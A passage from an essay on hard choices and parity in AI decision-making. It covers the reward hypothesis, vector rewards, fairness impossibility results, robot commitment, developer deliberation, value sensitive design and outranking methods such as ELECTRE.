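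Goodman also claims that Chang's theory gives criteria for identifying which problems AI cannot solve. This fits poorly with his earlier concession that there is no obvious way to tell in advance when a person will face a hard choice. An engineer who accepted the whole argument would still not know which decisions to withhold from a machine.

### Goals that no reward can represent

Goodman supports premise 3 by citing the reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. Goodman replies that the hypothesis fails whenever someone faces a hard choice.

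Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what the hypothesis requires. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions, and between lotteries over histories. They prove that a reward for each step can represent these preferences if and only if five axioms hold:

- Completeness, which here covers lotteries as well as single histories.
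- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, does not change which is preferable.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same step t to the start of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1.

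The value of a history that starts with step t and continues as h is then

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h),

where r(t) is the reward for the step. If the step earns 2, γ is 0.9 and the rest is worth 10, the whole history is worth 11.

In discussing completeness, Bowling and colleagues distinguish indifference between an apple and a banana from having no preference at all, and they cite Chang for the latter. Their theorem confirms part of what Goodman says, because it shows that no reward function can represent a person's goals if those goals leave some pair of outcomes unranked.

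But a goal can also fail the test without involving a hard choice. Bowling and colleagues show that a goal with a constraint can violate independence. Suppose a taxi company wants to make as many trips as possible while keeping its average safety margin at 0 or above.

| Plan | Trips per hour | Safety margin | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | yes |
| B | 10 | −2 | no |
| Half A, half C | 2 | 2 | yes |
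| Half B, half C | 5 | 1 | yes |

Plan C keeps the taxis in the garage, with no trips and a margin of 4. The company prefers A to B, because B is unsafe, but it prefers the mixture containing B to the mixture containing A. That violates independence, so no single reward can represent the company's preferences. Yet the company still knows which plan it prefers, and a program can find that plan by discarding those whose margin is too small and choosing the one with the most trips from the rest.

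*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), by David Abel and others, has examples of another kind, in which the reward can depend only on the current situation and action. For example, the owner of a robot that alternates between two rooms might want it to vacuum one and mop the other, without minding which. If each job in each room has its own reward, the two acceptable plans add up to the same total as the two unacceptable ones (vacuuming both rooms or mopping both), because each pair of plans includes every job in every room once. So the acceptable plans can't both score higher than the unacceptable ones. Letting the reward also depend on what the robot did in the previous room solves the problem.

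These examples matter because Goodman infers that if no reward function represents a goal, AI cannot achieve it. No reward function represents the taxi company's goal, but AI can achieve it.

### More than one reward

Some researchers reject premise 3 outright. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) responds to a paper in which David Silver, Sutton and others claimed that maximising reward is enough for every kind of intelligence. Vamplew and colleagues recommend vector rewards, which they consider the more general theory because a single reward is a vector with one entry.

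Their main technical complaint is that a weighted sum can miss good compromises. Suppose three job candidates score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for productivity and teamwork. With weight w on productivity, their totals are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two totals is always at least 5, so the balanced candidate never wins, even though no rival beats her on both scores. An employer who judges candidates by their weaker score would choose her. But the weaker score is also a single number, so the example counts against weighted sums without ruling out other single-number objectives.

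Priorities are a harder case. Vamplew and colleagues point out that no single number can represent a lexicographic order, such as one in which any gain in safety outweighs every gain in speed. The formula 11 × safety + speed does give the right order if both scores are whole numbers from 0 to 10 and nothing is uncertain, but it fails once outcomes are uncertain. A 5% chance of losing one point of safety lowers the expected total by 0.55, so a program that maximises that total would accept the risk in return for one more point of speed. A larger multiplier only reduces the risk the program will accept. The designer's priorities violate continuity, one of the five axioms.

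Vector rewards therefore show that machine learning does not always need a single-number objective, at least not from the start, but they don't provide a way to make a hard choice. Vamplew and colleagues assume that some measure of utility captures the right trade-off, and say that an agent with vector rewards can optimise it directly, but in a hard choice there may be no such measure. Vector rewards are still useful in hard choices, because an agent can learn in advance what to do under many trade-offs. If an employer then commits to putting more weight on teamwork, the system can change its recommendations at once.

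### Training a system to answer "on a par"

A more basic problem with premise 3 is that it treats two kinds of function as one. A utility function scores the options in a choice. A loss function, which engineers use to train most machine-learning systems, scores a system's answers by how far they are from the correct ones. Goodman treats utility, reward and objective functions as interchangeable for his purposes. On his conference poster, he argues that machine learning shares the limits of the utility model because machine-learning applications need a utility function.

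The difference matters because a system can learn to answer "on a par" while minimising an ordinary loss. Suppose people compare many pairs of desserts and label each pair "first better", "second better", "equally good" or "on a par". A program learns to assign a probability to each label. The usual loss for one pair is

−ln(probability assigned to the label that people chose).

If people label the pie and the sorbet "on a par", a program that gives this label a probability of 0.7 has a loss of 0.36, and one that gives it 0.2 has a loss of 1.61. Training favours the more accurate program. Although the loss is a single number that ranks the programs, it does not rank the desserts.

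The loss doesn't force the answers into a complete order either. Unlike the Bradley-Terry model, the program can reproduce the whole small-improvement pattern for the sorbet and the two pies. Both systems train on a single-number loss, but they differ in what they output.

Evolution is a rough parallel to training a machine on a single-number objective. Vamplew and colleagues describe evolution as optimising only reproductive fitness, yet it produced animals that pursue food, water, company and relief from pain as separate ends. If people who evolved this way can face hard choices, a single-number objective does not by itself prevent a machine from representing them.

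Laitinen and Sahlgren (2022), in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, also consider training a system on pairs of options that people have labelled "on a par". They think this would be much harder than learning ordinary comparisons, because parity is not transitive. We can work out who is taller from each person's height, but Laitinen and Sahlgren compare parity to love, which holds between two people and doesn't follow from facts about each separately. The data would then have to describe pairs, and a thousand options form 499,500 pairs.

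Their comparison with love goes too far. In the hiring example, a system only needs to record each candidate's total at the two ends of the employer's range of acceptable weights, because a candidate who is ahead at both ends is ahead at every weight in between. A+ is ahead of A at both ends, while B is ahead of both at one end and behind them at the other. The unranked relation is not transitive, but two numbers per candidate fully determine it, so a thousand candidates need two thousand numbers. This burden is also not special to parity, contrary to what Laitinen and Sahlgren suggest, because a system that tracks which comparisons are vague, or which options are incomparable, has to reproduce the same pattern.

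They are more convincing when they warn that differences in value aren't proportional to differences in description. A tenth car adds almost nothing to someone's life, even if the first made a great difference, and a machine may lose all its value when one part is missing. A system therefore needs people's evaluations, as well as descriptions of the options, to learn even what counts as a small improvement. The labels also need care, because if people say "on a par" whenever a comparison is tiring, the system will learn which comparisons are tiring. The small-improvement test would help separate these comparisons from real cases of parity.

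A system that correctly outputs "on a par" has recognised a hard choice but has not made it. Goodman would not count a random pick as resolving the choice, because resolving it requires a commitment. His argument therefore depends more on premise 5 than on mathematics. If machines cannot commit, even a machine with vector rewards or a partial order cannot resolve hard choices. If they can, a single-number training objective is no reason to think they would fail.

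### Preferences that people form by choosing

Goodman also argues against Stuart Russell's proposal that machines learn a person's reward function from her behaviour. If Chang is right, a person may have no settled preference until she chooses, and her choice may create a new reason. The machine would then have nothing to discover in advance.

As evidence, Goodman cites psychological research showing that people often construct preferences while answering questions about them. For example, people may rank two things in systematically different ways depending on whether they are asked to choose between them or to price each one. Another study found that even infants' preferences changed after they made a choice. He says this evidence is compatible with human rationality only if a rational person need not have complete preferences before choosing.

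Another explanation is that people are rational in many respects but misjudge prices. Systematic reversals suggest that the form of the question influences the answers, which could happen even when one option is better. Bowling and colleagues answer a related objection by separating people's goals from what they do to pursue them. The findings show that behaviour is an unreliable guide to fixed preferences, but not that the options were on a par.

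Even if Goodman is right about commitment, Russell's approach doesn't fail completely. Someone who commits to philosophy over law will start to act on it, and a machine that keeps observing her can learn her new preference. But the machine cannot learn this preference before she commits, and it should not treat its prediction as what she already wanted.

### Three conditions of fairness

Goodman's main illustration is an algorithm that recommends job candidates and must be fair to women and men. Its designers have to define fairness mathematically, and he cites a survey that lists more than twenty definitions. To show that these definitions conflict, he relies on a theorem from Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016).

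Their theorem concerns systems that give each person a score between 0 and 1 as an estimated probability. In the hiring case, it would be the probability that a candidate is suitable. The theorem involves three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: in each group, a fraction v of the people with score v are in fact suitable.
- Balance for the positive class: suitable candidates have the same average score in both groups.
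- Balance for the negative class: unsuitable candidates have the same average score in both groups.

In his paraphrase of the balance conditions, Goodman applies them to the people the algorithm recommends or rejects, while Kleinberg and colleagues apply them to people who really are suitable or unsuitable. He says balance means that if the algorithm recommends women who score x or more, it should also recommend men who do. An employer can meet that requirement by using the same cut-off for everyone, even when the scores are perfectly calibrated. Calibration and balance therefore don't conflict under his paraphrase, so his argument needs the original balance conditions.

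The conflict between those takes only a few lines to derive. Let p be a group's base rate, the fraction of its members who are suitable. Calibration makes the total of the scores at each level equal to the number of suitable people at that level. Adding up the levels, the group's average score must equal p. If x is the average score of its suitable members and y that of the others, then

xp + y(1 − p) = p, so y = (1 − x) × p/(1 − p).

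The balance conditions require x and y to be the same for a second group with base rate q, so

y = (1 − x) × q/(1 − q).

If p and q differ, and neither is 0 or 1, then p/(1 − p) and q/(1 − q) also differ. Both equations can hold only if 1 − x = 0, and then y = 0. Every suitable person must score 1 and everyone else 0, which is perfect prediction. Otherwise, all three conditions can be met only if the base rates are equal. Giving everyone the base rate as a score is then enough, though the employer learns nothing about individuals from it.

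A made-up example with two groups of 100 applicants shows what goes wrong when prediction is imperfect.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with score 0.8 | 50, of whom 40 suitable | 20, of whom 16 suitable |
| Applicants with score 0.2 | 50, of whom 10 suitable | 80, of whom 16 suitable |
| Base rate | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Average score of suitable applicants | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Average score of unsuitable applicants | 0.32 | 0.24 |

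The scores are calibrated because, in both groups, 80% of the applicants who score 0.8 are suitable, as are 20% of those who score 0.2. But an employer who interviews everyone who scores 0.8 will meet 80% of the suitable applicants in group 1 and only 50% in group 2. Giving all 200 applicants the same score, say 0.4, would restore both kinds of balance, but the scores would no longer be calibrated.

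Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that scores can nearly meet the three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. They connect the theorem to a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Julia Angwin and others objected that the tool's errors put black defendants at a disadvantage, which amounts to a failure of balance. Defenders replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for black and white defendants, which can be true even when balance fails.

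### From conflict to parity

Goodman concludes that choosing a measure of fairness is a hard choice between definitions that are on a par. The theorem doesn't support this conclusion. It shows that no scoring system can have all three properties in ordinary conditions, but not how two systems compare in fairness when each lacks one of the properties. Similarly, shoppers often can't have both the cheapest product and the best one, but in many such cases one purchase is still clearly better.

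Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend a way to settle the conflict, but they call calibration crucial for a risk tool. If the same score meant a higher risk in one group than in the other, a judge would have an incentive to treat defendants with that score differently depending on their group. Someone who finds this decisive could rank calibration first for courts and choose another definition for advertising. On that view, designers face several easier choices in different settings, and may not need to decide which definition is best in general.

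Goodman also draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who described some concepts as essentially contested, meaning that people dispute their proper use, argument cannot settle the dispute, and each side still has respectable reasons. Fairness may well be such a concept, but two people can disagree about it while each has a firm ranking of the definitions, and then neither faces a hard choice. Equal treatment and equal outcomes may also be two different values that share a name, in which case asking which is "fairer" is the wrong question.

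The small-improvement test would provide better evidence, though Goodman doesn't apply it here. A person might understand both the calibrated system above and a rival that achieves both kinds of balance, yet be unable to say which is fairer. The test would then improve the calibrated system slightly, so that suitable applicants in group 2 average 0.51 instead of 0.50 and nothing else gets worse. If she still couldn't say which is fairer, the original two systems were not equally fair in her judgement. That would show a gap in her ranking, but vagueness or ignorance could still explain it.

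Even if the definitions are on a par, the conflict between them affects people as well as AI. The theorem applies to any method of assigning scores, and Kleinberg and colleagues note that human decision-makers face the same criticism. A panel of people scoring job applicants could not satisfy all three conditions either. Goodman again needs premise 5 to explain why people could resolve the conflict and machines could not.

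Goodman introduces the case by saying that if AI can resolve hard choices, it must also be able to resolve those in its own design. This doesn't follow if the premise means only that AI can resolve some hard choices. A system might be competent to choose a holiday destination but have no standing to choose the standard of fairness by which it will judge people.

### Whether people should hand over hard choices

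Goodman says that delegating some hard choices to AI is both impossible and unconscionable. But if only people can commit, nobody can delegate a commitment, so there would be nothing to forbid. People can still let a machine's output take the place of a commitment that nobody made. His warning makes most sense when applied to that substitution, but then it would apply equally to deciding by coin toss, and it doesn't depend on whether machine learning uses a single number.

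He supports the warning with cases of drifting. The main character in Albert Camus's *The Stranger* drifts into murder, and Hannah Arendt was troubled by people under the Nazis who went along without conviction. But in both cases one option was plainly terrible, so the options were not on a par. The cases show that a person can do wrong by not thinking about a choice. If two options really are on a par, drifting into one does not mean taking the worse one.

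Goodman also gives a small example of a hard choice, whether to go to Italy or Ethiopia for a holiday. Letting an app decide would hardly be unconscionable, and Chang regards drifting as rational. Goodman's conclusion is more plausible for choices that affect other people or express what a person or institution stands for. A court that adopts a standard of fairness owes defendants a reason for it, and the fact that software selected the standard is a poor reason, even if the selection was permissible.

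Goodman accepts that people should delegate many decisions to machines, and he says that once people have committed to a conception of fairness, engineers can build it into an AI system. He concludes that people should choose the objective and that machines may then apply it.

### Robots that apply someone else's commitment

Laitinen and Sahlgren agree with Goodman that robots can't commit. A commitment, like a promise or a contract, creates reasons because someone with the authority to make it does so. Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that robots lack this authority because they have no will of their own and no personal autonomy that others should respect. This argument is about moral status, and it depends more on what robots are like now than on how engineers train them.

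Laitinen and Sahlgren are less optimistic than Goodman about building in people's commitments beforehand. They object that a robot programmed always to choose P over R, when the two are on a par, will not recognise the choice as hard. On Chang's view this is less of a defect than it seems, because a person who has committed to P also has most reason to choose P. But the person can notice that she no longer stands behind her commitment and withdraw it, while the robot keeps choosing P until someone reprograms it.

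They also expect the programmed commitment to create new hard choices, for example between P and an improved version of R. Whether it does depends on what the designers commit to. An employer who commits to a weight of exactly 0.6 on productivity will rank A above B, by 6.4 to 6.2, and an improved B with 8.6 for teamwork above A, by 6.44 to 6.4. An exact weight settles every such comparison, but the employer may have no reason for that much precision. If she commits only to valuing productivity highly, she still has to decide how much better at teamwork B would have to be to rank above A.

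Laitinen and Sahlgren's strongest objection is about authority. Only the chair of a meeting can run it, and nobody can make the meeting's decision for it in advance. The designer of a faulty voting machine has power over an election but no right to settle it. Similarly, designers can determine what a robot does without having the authority to commit the people it affects. Users are better placed to have that authority, but if the robot acts independently, Laitinen and Sahlgren don't think its choices are the user's. A delivery robot could stop and phone its owner whenever it met a hard choice, but it would then be less autonomous. They end by suggesting a closer look at a simpler policy, in which the robot treats the options as good enough and flips a coin.

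### Incommensurability and the automation of work

Allan McCay, a legal scholar at the University of Sydney, reaches a milder conclusion from a different premise. He is concerned with values that have no common unit, whether or not the choice between them is hard. In *Apples, oranges and interdisciplinary teams*, an LSJ article for lawyers, he gives the example of a judge who must weigh an offender's culpability against the protection of the community. Nobody can say how many units of one are worth a unit of the other, so he expects the task to be difficult for AI that works by maximising quantities.

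In *Can consciousness and free will help us compete with robots?*, McCay (2019) takes this idea from David Hodgson, an Australian judge and philosopher. Hodgson speculated that consciousness and a form of free will evolved because they helped our ancestors respond well to incommensurable considerations. If so, machines without consciousness would lack an ability that architects and judges use every day.

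The lack of a common unit is a weak basis for this conclusion. As the slice of pie and the lifetime achievement showed, people can rank options without one, and a system can learn such rankings from examples. McCay anticipates this objection and replies that a system which copies past sentences may fail in cases unlike the earlier ones. This is a reasonable worry about any system that learns from examples, but whether the system would fail is an empirical question. Judges have no exchange rate either, so the lack of one does not separate them from machines. The explanation of judges' advantage therefore has to come from Hodgson's theory of consciousness, which McCay offers as a possibility.

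McCay returned to the subject in *Apples and oranges* (*AI & Society*, 2025). In his summary of the article, he says that incommensurability could slow the full automation of fields such as law but would not stop it entirely. He coins the word "superishintelligence" for a system that excels at many cognitive tasks but can't respond rationally to conflicts between incommensurable values. He also thinks the problem makes it harder to align AI with human values, and suggests developing models that recognise when they face such a conflict. Unlike Goodman, he leaves open whether machines will overcome the difficulty. In *An incommensurability benchmark* (2026), he writes that models might get better at novel cases and proposes measuring this with "a sort of Turing Test of incommensurability".

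Such a test would need to score clear cases and hard choices differently. Where incommensurable values still yield a clear ranking, examiners can check whether the system finds it. In a hard choice no option is the correct answer, so agreement with a human judge's pick would prove little. Examiners could instead improve one option slightly to see whether the system still treats the choice as open, then improve it greatly to see whether the system changes its answer.

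## Hard choices made by AI developers

Goodman leaves the choice of an AI system's objective to people. In practice, developers usually make that choice before most of the people the system will affect have heard of it. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2019) look for hard choices at this stage, in decisions about what a system can recognise, how well it must work and who can object to it. Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021) revised the argument and turned it into a general framework in a journal article, *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*.

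### From one chooser to many

In most of Chang's examples, one person chooses for herself. Dobbe and colleagues apply parity to a system's stakeholders, meaning everyone who builds, uses or is affected by it. Stakeholders differ in their interests, their view of the problem and their power over the result, so every hard choice in development is political. Dobbe and colleagues define a hard choice as a case of parity that people must deliberate about before engineers can put the options on a common scale. In the hiring example, people would have to agree on a weight for productivity before anyone wrote the scoring program.

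A hard choice means something different for a group than for one person. Suppose a police force can run a face-matching program on a lax or a strict setting. The force thinks one wrong match cancels out the benefit of one correct match, while a civil liberties group thinks it cancels out the benefit of ten.

| Setting | Correct matches | Wrong matches | Police score | Civil liberties score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
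| Lax | 90 | 20 | 70 | −110 |
| Lax, slightly improved | 92 | 20 | 72 | −108 |
| Strict | 60 | 5 | 55 | 10 |

If one setting counts as better than another only when both sides prefer it, the improved lax setting is better than the original lax setting, but neither lax setting is better or worse than the strict one. The two sides' combined ranking therefore shows the small-improvement pattern, even though neither side finds the choice hard.

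The difference matters because parity makes either option acceptable, while in a disagreement one side may be wrong. If the police underestimate the harm of a wrong match, their commitment to the lax setting doesn't make it a good choice. Dobbe and colleagues do not distinguish parity from disagreement, but their main remedy suits disagreement well. Following the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, they treat dissent as the way democracies learn that a policy needs changing, and they want developers to give stakeholders ways to object throughout development.

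The 2021 article also uses "commitment" differently from Chang, to mean a pledge that developers make to stakeholders about how a system will operate. Stakeholders can hold a company to such a pledge, but it does not give those who objected a new reason to want the chosen design.

### Three kinds of vagueness

Dobbe and colleagues trace disputes about the safety of AI systems to vagueness. They use the word broadly, for situations that developers try and fail to model as technical uncertainty. They use the puzzle of when a heap of sand stops being a heap to distinguish three views of vagueness, and they link each view to a way of getting feedback on AI systems.

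| View | The heap | Feedback it favours | Weakness they see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | An exact number of grains marks the boundary, but nobody knows it | Learning people's preferences from their behaviour | Behaviour can be hard to observe, and observing it can amount to surveillance |
| Ontic incomparabilism | Even complete knowledge would not favour one boundary over another | Refusal, as when critics compare facial recognition to plutonium | Refusal alone may not produce a fairer society |
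| Semantic indeterminism | The boundary is wherever a community's usage puts it | Measures of bias and equitable outcomes | "Fairness" means different things inside and outside machine learning |

Dobbe and colleagues conclude that developers need all three kinds of feedback, as well as dissent. In 2019, they also criticised formal proposals such as Eckersley's for trying to settle at the outset both what to decide and how to decide it, although the problem keeps changing as people develop and use the system.

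The classification groups ignorance, incomparability and vagueness together, although Chang treats them as rival explanations. It is also hard to apply. Mark Zuckerberg once said he would bet that a mathematical law governs whom and what people care about. The 2019 paper presents this remark as an example of semantic indeterminacy, but the 2021 article presents it as an example of epistemicism. The later label fits better, because an undiscovered law would be an unknown fact.

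### Facial recognition, stage by stage

In a 2019 paper, Dobbe and colleagues describe a dispute over Rekognition, a facial recognition tool from Amazon Web Services that lets customers supply their own images and searches. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used the tool to compare photographs of members of Congress with a set of public arrest photographs. The ACLU reported false matches, a disproportionate 40% of which were for people of colour, and concluded that the tool was unsafe for uses such as law enforcement. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold, the minimum confidence score for reporting a match, below the level recommended for such a risky task. It also objected that the ACLU had not explained how it built its set of photographs.

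Dobbe and colleagues think the two sides meant different things by "safe". Amazon meant that the tool worked as agreed with the customers who paid for it. The ACLU wanted protection for people who had never agreed to anything. The paper then examines the choices at each stage:

- **Design.** Amazon could build in limits on how customers use the tool, or let it extract whatever signals make it most accurate. Dobbe and colleagues ask designers to rule out features and uses that work technically but are inappropriate in context. If stakeholders still object, not building the system should remain an option.
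- **Training.** Engineers have to divide scarce time between verification, which checks a system against its specification, and validation, which checks how it behaves in use. Amazon's engineers had common commercial tasks in mind and set confidence levels through internal tests. The ACLU's search exposed a weakness in validation. Amazon provided a slider for the threshold, with advice on settings for different uses, but some of the values appeared arbitrary.
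- **Deployment.** People affected by a system may have "exit", the ability to leave it, or "voice", the ability to change it. If Rekognition is a matter of private contracts, exit matters more and private certification might be enough. If it is more like a public utility, people need voice and publicly guaranteed legal protections. Dobbe and colleagues want some of both, such as an opt-out for vulnerable groups and an agreement that contractors must pass on to the people whose data they use.

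The case is good evidence that technical settings determine whom a system protects, but weaker evidence that developers face hard choices in Chang's sense. Verification and validation compete for staff time, but a company should do both, and the same is true of exit and voice. Part of the dispute was also factual, since better records would have shown how the ACLU built its set of photographs.

The paper's everyday example, a dieter choosing a banana over a doughnut, has a similar problem. Nutrition and taste are incommensurable, but the dieter's goal makes the banana the better option, so the choice is not hard. The confidence threshold is a better candidate for a hard choice, because a person who cares about both wrong matches and missed suspects might find a strict and a lax setting on a par. The small-improvement test could check this, but Dobbe and colleagues do not apply it.

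### What changed by 2021

The 2021 article drops the Rekognition case, renames the three stages and adds one before them.

| Stage in 2021 | Stage in 2019 | Dilemma in 2021 | What developers need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sociotechnical specification | none | Inclusion or resolution | Solidarity |
| Featurization | Design | Leaving out features or including the wrong ones | Context discernment |
| Optimization | Training | Verification or validation | Stewardship |
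| Integration | Deployment | Exit or voice | Public accountability |

In the added stage, developers decide whom the system is for and who should help define the problem. Amazon would have had to decide whether groups like the ACLU should have a say before anyone designed the tool. Including more people builds trust but makes it harder to agree on workable requirements. Dobbe and colleagues recommend resolving in advance only the disagreements that would stop the system from operating successfully, and leaving the rest to stakeholders. This rule depends heavily on who defines success, since a company could say that only a legal ban would stop its product from operating successfully.

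The later article also separates two ideas that the earlier one treated as one. "Normative uncertainty" now means unknown features of the environment that a system must learn to behave optimally. "Normative indeterminacy" means that people lack agreed standards, so there may be nothing yet for the system to learn.

In 2019, Dobbe and colleagues told developers to take a political stance. By 2021, they considered this focus too narrow, because developers answer to more powerful people and a few companies control much of the software and infrastructure. They therefore called for outside oversight and deliberation by citizens, especially for systems built by companies and governments.

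### Why stipulation is not enough

On Chang's view, stipulation settles borderline cases but not hard choices. If the trouble with "safe" is vagueness, it seems that Amazon could stipulate that a search is safe at a confidence of, say, 95%, and nobody would need to deliberate. Dobbe and colleagues appear inconsistent, because they attribute the problem to vagueness but demand the kind of deliberation that Chang's argument supports only for hard choices.

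Part of the answer is that they use "vagueness" more broadly than Chang does. If a correct threshold exists but nobody knows it, stipulating a different one is a mistake. The objection is most serious for semantic indeterminism, where the boundary depends on how people use a word.

In *Against metaphysics by fiat*, Zeller (2025) argues that a decree cannot settle even a borderline case of a vague word. A borderline bald man resembles bald people in some ways and people who are not bald in others, so there are reasons for either answer. Zeller takes a question to be settled only when the reasons for one answer are conclusive, and an arbitrary choice does not make them conclusive. A declaration can change the situation only if the speaker has the authority to make it. Someone in charge of the rules of a ball game can declare that a ball landing on the goal line is a goal, but nobody has that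 authority over the word "bald".

This suggests the strongest reply for Dobbe and colleagues. Amazon can define "safe" in its own contracts, but it has no authority to define it for everyone whose face the police might search. The definition needs deliberation to gain that authority, even if deliberating uncovers no hidden answer. This reply works whether the problem is vagueness or parity, and it matches Laitinen and Sahlgren's point that power over a voting machine gives its designer no right to settle an election. It also holds even if Zeller is wrong about what settles a question. Chang could say that an arbitrary decision can settle a question without conclusive reasons, but the decision would still have to come from someone entitled to make it.

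However, the reply doesn't justify deliberating about everything. Chang finds vagueness most plausible where people must draw a line among very similar things, such as when they decide at which drop of perfume a foul smell stops being disgusting. Choosing between thresholds of 94% and 95% is often like this. Once people with the right authority have agreed roughly how strict the tool should be, an engineer can pick a number. Whether the police should use the tool at all is a different kind of question. Wang, in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, doubts that arbitrary picking is always wrong, even in hard choices. Dobbe and colleagues therefore go too far when they call deliberation the goal of AI safety rather than just the procedure for ensuring it.

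If Zeller is right, Chang loses one of her arguments that hard choices are not vague, because stipulation fails in vague cases as well as in hard choices. This would do little to weaken the 2019 work of Dobbe and colleagues, who adopted her view as a useful way to analyse development without claiming that it was philosophically superior.

### Parity in value sensitive design

In 2022, the philosopher Atay Kozlovski applied the concept of parity to value sensitive design, an approach that Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn originally developed. Designers who follow it identify stakeholders, find out what they value and study which technical features promote those values. Kozlovski's main example is a choice between two nuclear reactors. One scores 8 for security and 4 for sustainability, and the other scores 3 and 9. If no exchange rate connects the two scales, adding the scores makes no sense.

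He examines three existing methods for resolving such conflicts:

- **Value dams and flows.** Designers survey stakeholders, avoid features that even a small group strongly opposes (dams) and include those that many people want (flows). Kozlovski objects that what people prefer is not necessarily what designers ought to do.
- **A substantive ethical theory.** Aimee van Wynsberghe's framework for healthcare robots, for example, relies on attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness. These values can conflict with each other, and the theory does not rank them.
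- **Values hierarchies.** Ibo van de Poel turns values into norms and norms into design requirements. When requirements conflict, designers reinterpret them or invent a new option. Biofuels, for example, cut emissions but can raise food prices. Relaxing "no competition with food" to "minimise competition" allows fuels that compete less. Kozlovski objects that several interpretations may be acceptable, and the method doesn't say which to choose.

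Kozlovski advises the designer to begin with an ordinary evaluation. If a security score of 3 is unacceptable, she should choose the first reactor. If the reactors are equally good, she can pick at random. If they are on a par, more evaluation won't help, and the people responsible should commit to one. For instance, a society could commit to sustainability as part of a green identity, and so create a reason to build the second reactor.

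He adds a rule of thumb that the people who commit should be the people affected. Suppose a social media company must choose between showing users a range of opinions and showing them posts they will probably agree with. The company, each user, or the public or its government could commit, depending on how far the effects reach.

Kozlovski thinks this completes all three methods. Designers can follow a survey when the options are on a par, because neither is wrong and the answers reveal the group's commitment. Commitment also resolves conflicts within an ethical theory and selects one of several acceptable interpretations in a hierarchy.

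The advice about surveys is the least convincing part. A survey records what people already prefer, whereas a commitment creates a new reason, and a majority's answers do not commit the minority. Kozlovski also rules out equality too quickly. He says such different reactors cannot be equally good because equally good options would be completely interchangeable. But two different reactors can cost the same, and they could be equally good in the same way. Raising the second reactor's security score to 3.1 would be a better test.

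Kozlovski is more precise than Dobbe and colleagues about when a commitment is appropriate, because he requires designers to establish first that neither option is better. But he says little about what happens when the people affected disagree or when one of them can impose a decision, the problems Dobbe and colleagues put first.

Searches found no real project that has used either framework, and Dobbe and colleagues describe theirs as conceptual and preliminary. Value sensitive design itself has a longer record of use. In a project at Aalto University in Finland, researchers expected solar panels to conflict, perhaps irresolvably, with preserving a heritage site. They tested prototypes and found a potentially acceptable compromise in a design with "subtle visibility". They might never have found it if they had declared the original options on a par and committed to one.

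## Computational models of indecision

Decades before Kozlovski told designers to check that neither option is better, decision-support software could report this. The best-known method is ELECTRE, a French acronym for "elimination and choice translating reality". Bernard Roy, a French operations researcher, developed it from 1968 onwards, according to *Method Chunks Selection by Multicriteria Techniques* (2009).

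### Outranking instead of adding up

ELECTRE compares options two at a time, without giving either a total score. The simplest version works like this:

1. Give each criterion a weight, so that the weights add up to 1.
2. Add up the weights of the criteria on which option a scores at least as high as option b. This sum is the concordance index.
3. If the index reaches a threshold s, and no criterion counts too heavily against a, then a outranks b.
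4. Repeat with a and b swapped. If each outranks the other, treat them as equally good. If neither does, leave them unranked.

In the hiring example, A scored 8 for productivity and 4 for teamwork, B scored 5 and 8, and A+ scored 8.2 and 4. Suppose both criteria have equal weight and s = 0.7.

| Pair | Index for the first | Index for the second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | unranked |
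| A+ and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | unranked |
| A+ and A | 1 | 0.5 | A+ outranks A |

This is the complete small-improvement pattern, and it requires no exchange rate between productivity and teamwork. A weight works like a number of votes, and the size of a candidate's lead does not affect the index.

Two criteria are too few to show what ELECTRE adds to Pareto methods, because with equal weights any threshold above 0.5 requires both to agree. *Optimization by Hybridization of a Genetic Algorithm with the PROMOTHEE Method* (2020) gives the usual range for the threshold s as 0.5 to 1 minus the smallest weight, so a threshold of 0.7 with equal weights needs at least four criteria. If candidate C scores 8, 7, 7 and 2 on four such criteria and D scores 6, 6, 6 and 8, C leads on three of them. Its index is therefore 0.75, which exceeds the threshold, so C outranks D.

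If the fourth criterion is honesty, an employer may not accept that result. ELECTRE lets her set a veto threshold of, say, 5 points on honesty. C is 6 points behind D, so it no longer outranks D, however well it does on the other criteria, and the pair becomes unranked.

*Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) contrasts such gaps with those in "robust" methods, which rank a over b only if every model that fits the user's statements ranks them that way. Asking the user more questions could in principle close the gaps in a robust method. A gap in ELECTRE can remain even when the user has nothing more to add, but it depends on her settings as well as on the options. With s = 0.5, for example, A and B would outrank each other, and ELECTRE would treat them as equally good.

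A model that leaves some pairs unranked can still rank the others inconsistently. If four equally weighted criteria rank four candidates in the orders WXYZ, XYZW, YZWX and ZWXY, then W outranks X, X outranks Y, Y outranks Z, and Z outranks W, each with an index of 0.75.

Conditional preference networks, or CP-nets, record what a person prefers with everything else equal, without using weights. These preferences can depend on other features, as when someone prefers white wine with fish but red with meat. *More-or-Less CP-Networks* (2012) explains that every such network produces a partial order. For example, someone who prefers fish to meat and a window table to one in the corridor has not ranked fish in the corridor against meat by the window. Adding a dessert she likes to the fish dinner improves it but still leaves the two dinners unranked.

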